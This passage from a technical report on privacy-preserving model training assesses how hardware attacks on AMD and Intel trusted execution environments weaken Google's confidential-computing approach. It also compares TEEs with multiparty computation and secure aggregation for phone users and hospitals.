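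Google's system relies on the hardware to keep memory secret and to sign only true attestations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke one or both of these protections on the AMD and Intel technologies the system uses.

Some attacks require physical access. In September 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and elsewhere disclosed Battering RAM, an attack that uses a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven (2025) warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out such an attack without leaving a trace. In October, TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to SecurityWeek, it also defeats the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs, which depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

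In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a similar device from $159 of parts. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Memory encryption does not detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the team read a protected virtual machine's memory and obtained a valid attestation that did not match the program running.

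Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fixes. This limit is reasonable if the worry is another customer or a remote hacker, but it leaves a serious gap if the worry is the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could tamper with a server during delivery, or that law enforcement could compel access. Compelled access brings back the central model's problem with court orders.

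Other attacks need only software that the provider already controls:

- StackWarp, from January 2026, affects five generations of AMD processors. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) announcement explains that it bypasses the protection without reading the virtual machine's unencrypted memory. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated the flaw as low severity and issued patches.
- Fabricked exploits the firmware that starts the server. Tom's Hardware points out that AMD's own threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, because cloud providers control it.
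- *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*, both publicised in November 2026, let a malicious host read data in AMD's confidential virtual machines. Mior can also forge attestations. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page, AMD planned to give server makers the remaining firmware for EPYC server chips in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior.

Intel's chips have such flaws too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for TDX vulnerabilities that it rated as high severity.

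Vendors do fix this second group, so contributors need to know whether a machine has the fixes. Google's access policies set a minimum security version for AMD firmware, and the key service can refuse machines with older firmware. This check cannot protect data that an attacker read before the fix existed.

A *side channel* reveals information indirectly, for example through a program's timing or its pattern of memory use. If one phone's upload takes much longer to process than another's, the operator may learn how much its owner typed. A published ρ covers the noisy models but not these observations. AMD responded to *SNPeek*, a study of privacy applications, by saying that the techniques were already known and out of scope, though its newer chips add some protection. Intel replied to another study, *TDXRay* (2026), that programmers can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidelines for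 software inside the TEE, which makes the training program's author responsible for part of the hardware's security.

Forged attestations are the most serious threat to a system with a central key service. An attacker who can pass off a malicious program as the approved one could, in principle, request the keys to every upload under that program's policy, whereas reading one machine's memory exposes only what that machine is processing. The key service could reduce this risk by also checking which physical machine sent the request and who controls it.

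### Trusting a chip maker or trusting a second operator

TEEs and MPC both replace the trusted curator, but they fail for different reasons.

| | Noise shares and secure aggregation | Noise drawn by MPC servers | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What contributors must trust | That enough other contributors are real and honest | That at least one server's operator does not collude | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
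| How a cloud provider could defeat it | By enrolling fake contributors, or hosting the real ones | By hosting every server | By attacking the hardware or exploiting a side channel |
| What a failure exposes | Updates with a small share of the noise | Exact updates | Raw data, exact sums and the noise |
| Whether outsiders can check the server's program | Not from the protocol alone | Not from the protocol alone | Yes, with attestation and published code |
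| Main practical cost | Contributors must compute updates and stay online | Hours or days per million noise values over long distances | Protected GPUs for large models |

When a million phone owners share data with one company, a TEE looks like the better choice. The company picks the servers and can create accounts, so phone owners have little reason to trust that the server operators aren't colluding or that the other participants are honest. A TEE at least involves a second company, the chip maker, and lets outsiders read the code. This argument is weaker if the cloud provider also designs the chips, as Google does for the TPUs in its *Private AI Compute in the cloud*.

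Twenty organisations have more options. They know one another and can run MPC servers on their own premises or with competing providers, which makes it believable that the servers won't collude. Each organisation can also add its own noise to hide individual records, without relying on anyone else. In the running example with 50,000 people per organisation, a TEE would lower the noise length from 0.14 to 0.03. It could also match the records of a patient who appears in three hospitals' data and clip her combined update once. But all the hospitals' raw records would then be in one place, protected by a type of hardware that researchers broke several times in 2026. A TEE would not help an organisation that wants to hide its whole dataset, because the noise length would still be 1,600.

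Contributors can also combine the two methods, so that an attacker has to defeat both. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that does this for statistics about Android's safety features. Each phone sends one encrypted message. The server can add the messages without decrypting them, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the noisy total. The server runs inside a TEE, which proves that it is using the published program. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, but a broken TEE would not expose any individual's data, because the server never decrypts it.

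So far the system only computes sums. Federated training needs sums of updates, so in principle it could use the same protection. But the phones would again have to compute those updates themselves in every round, and Google would lose most of what it gained by collecting the data first.
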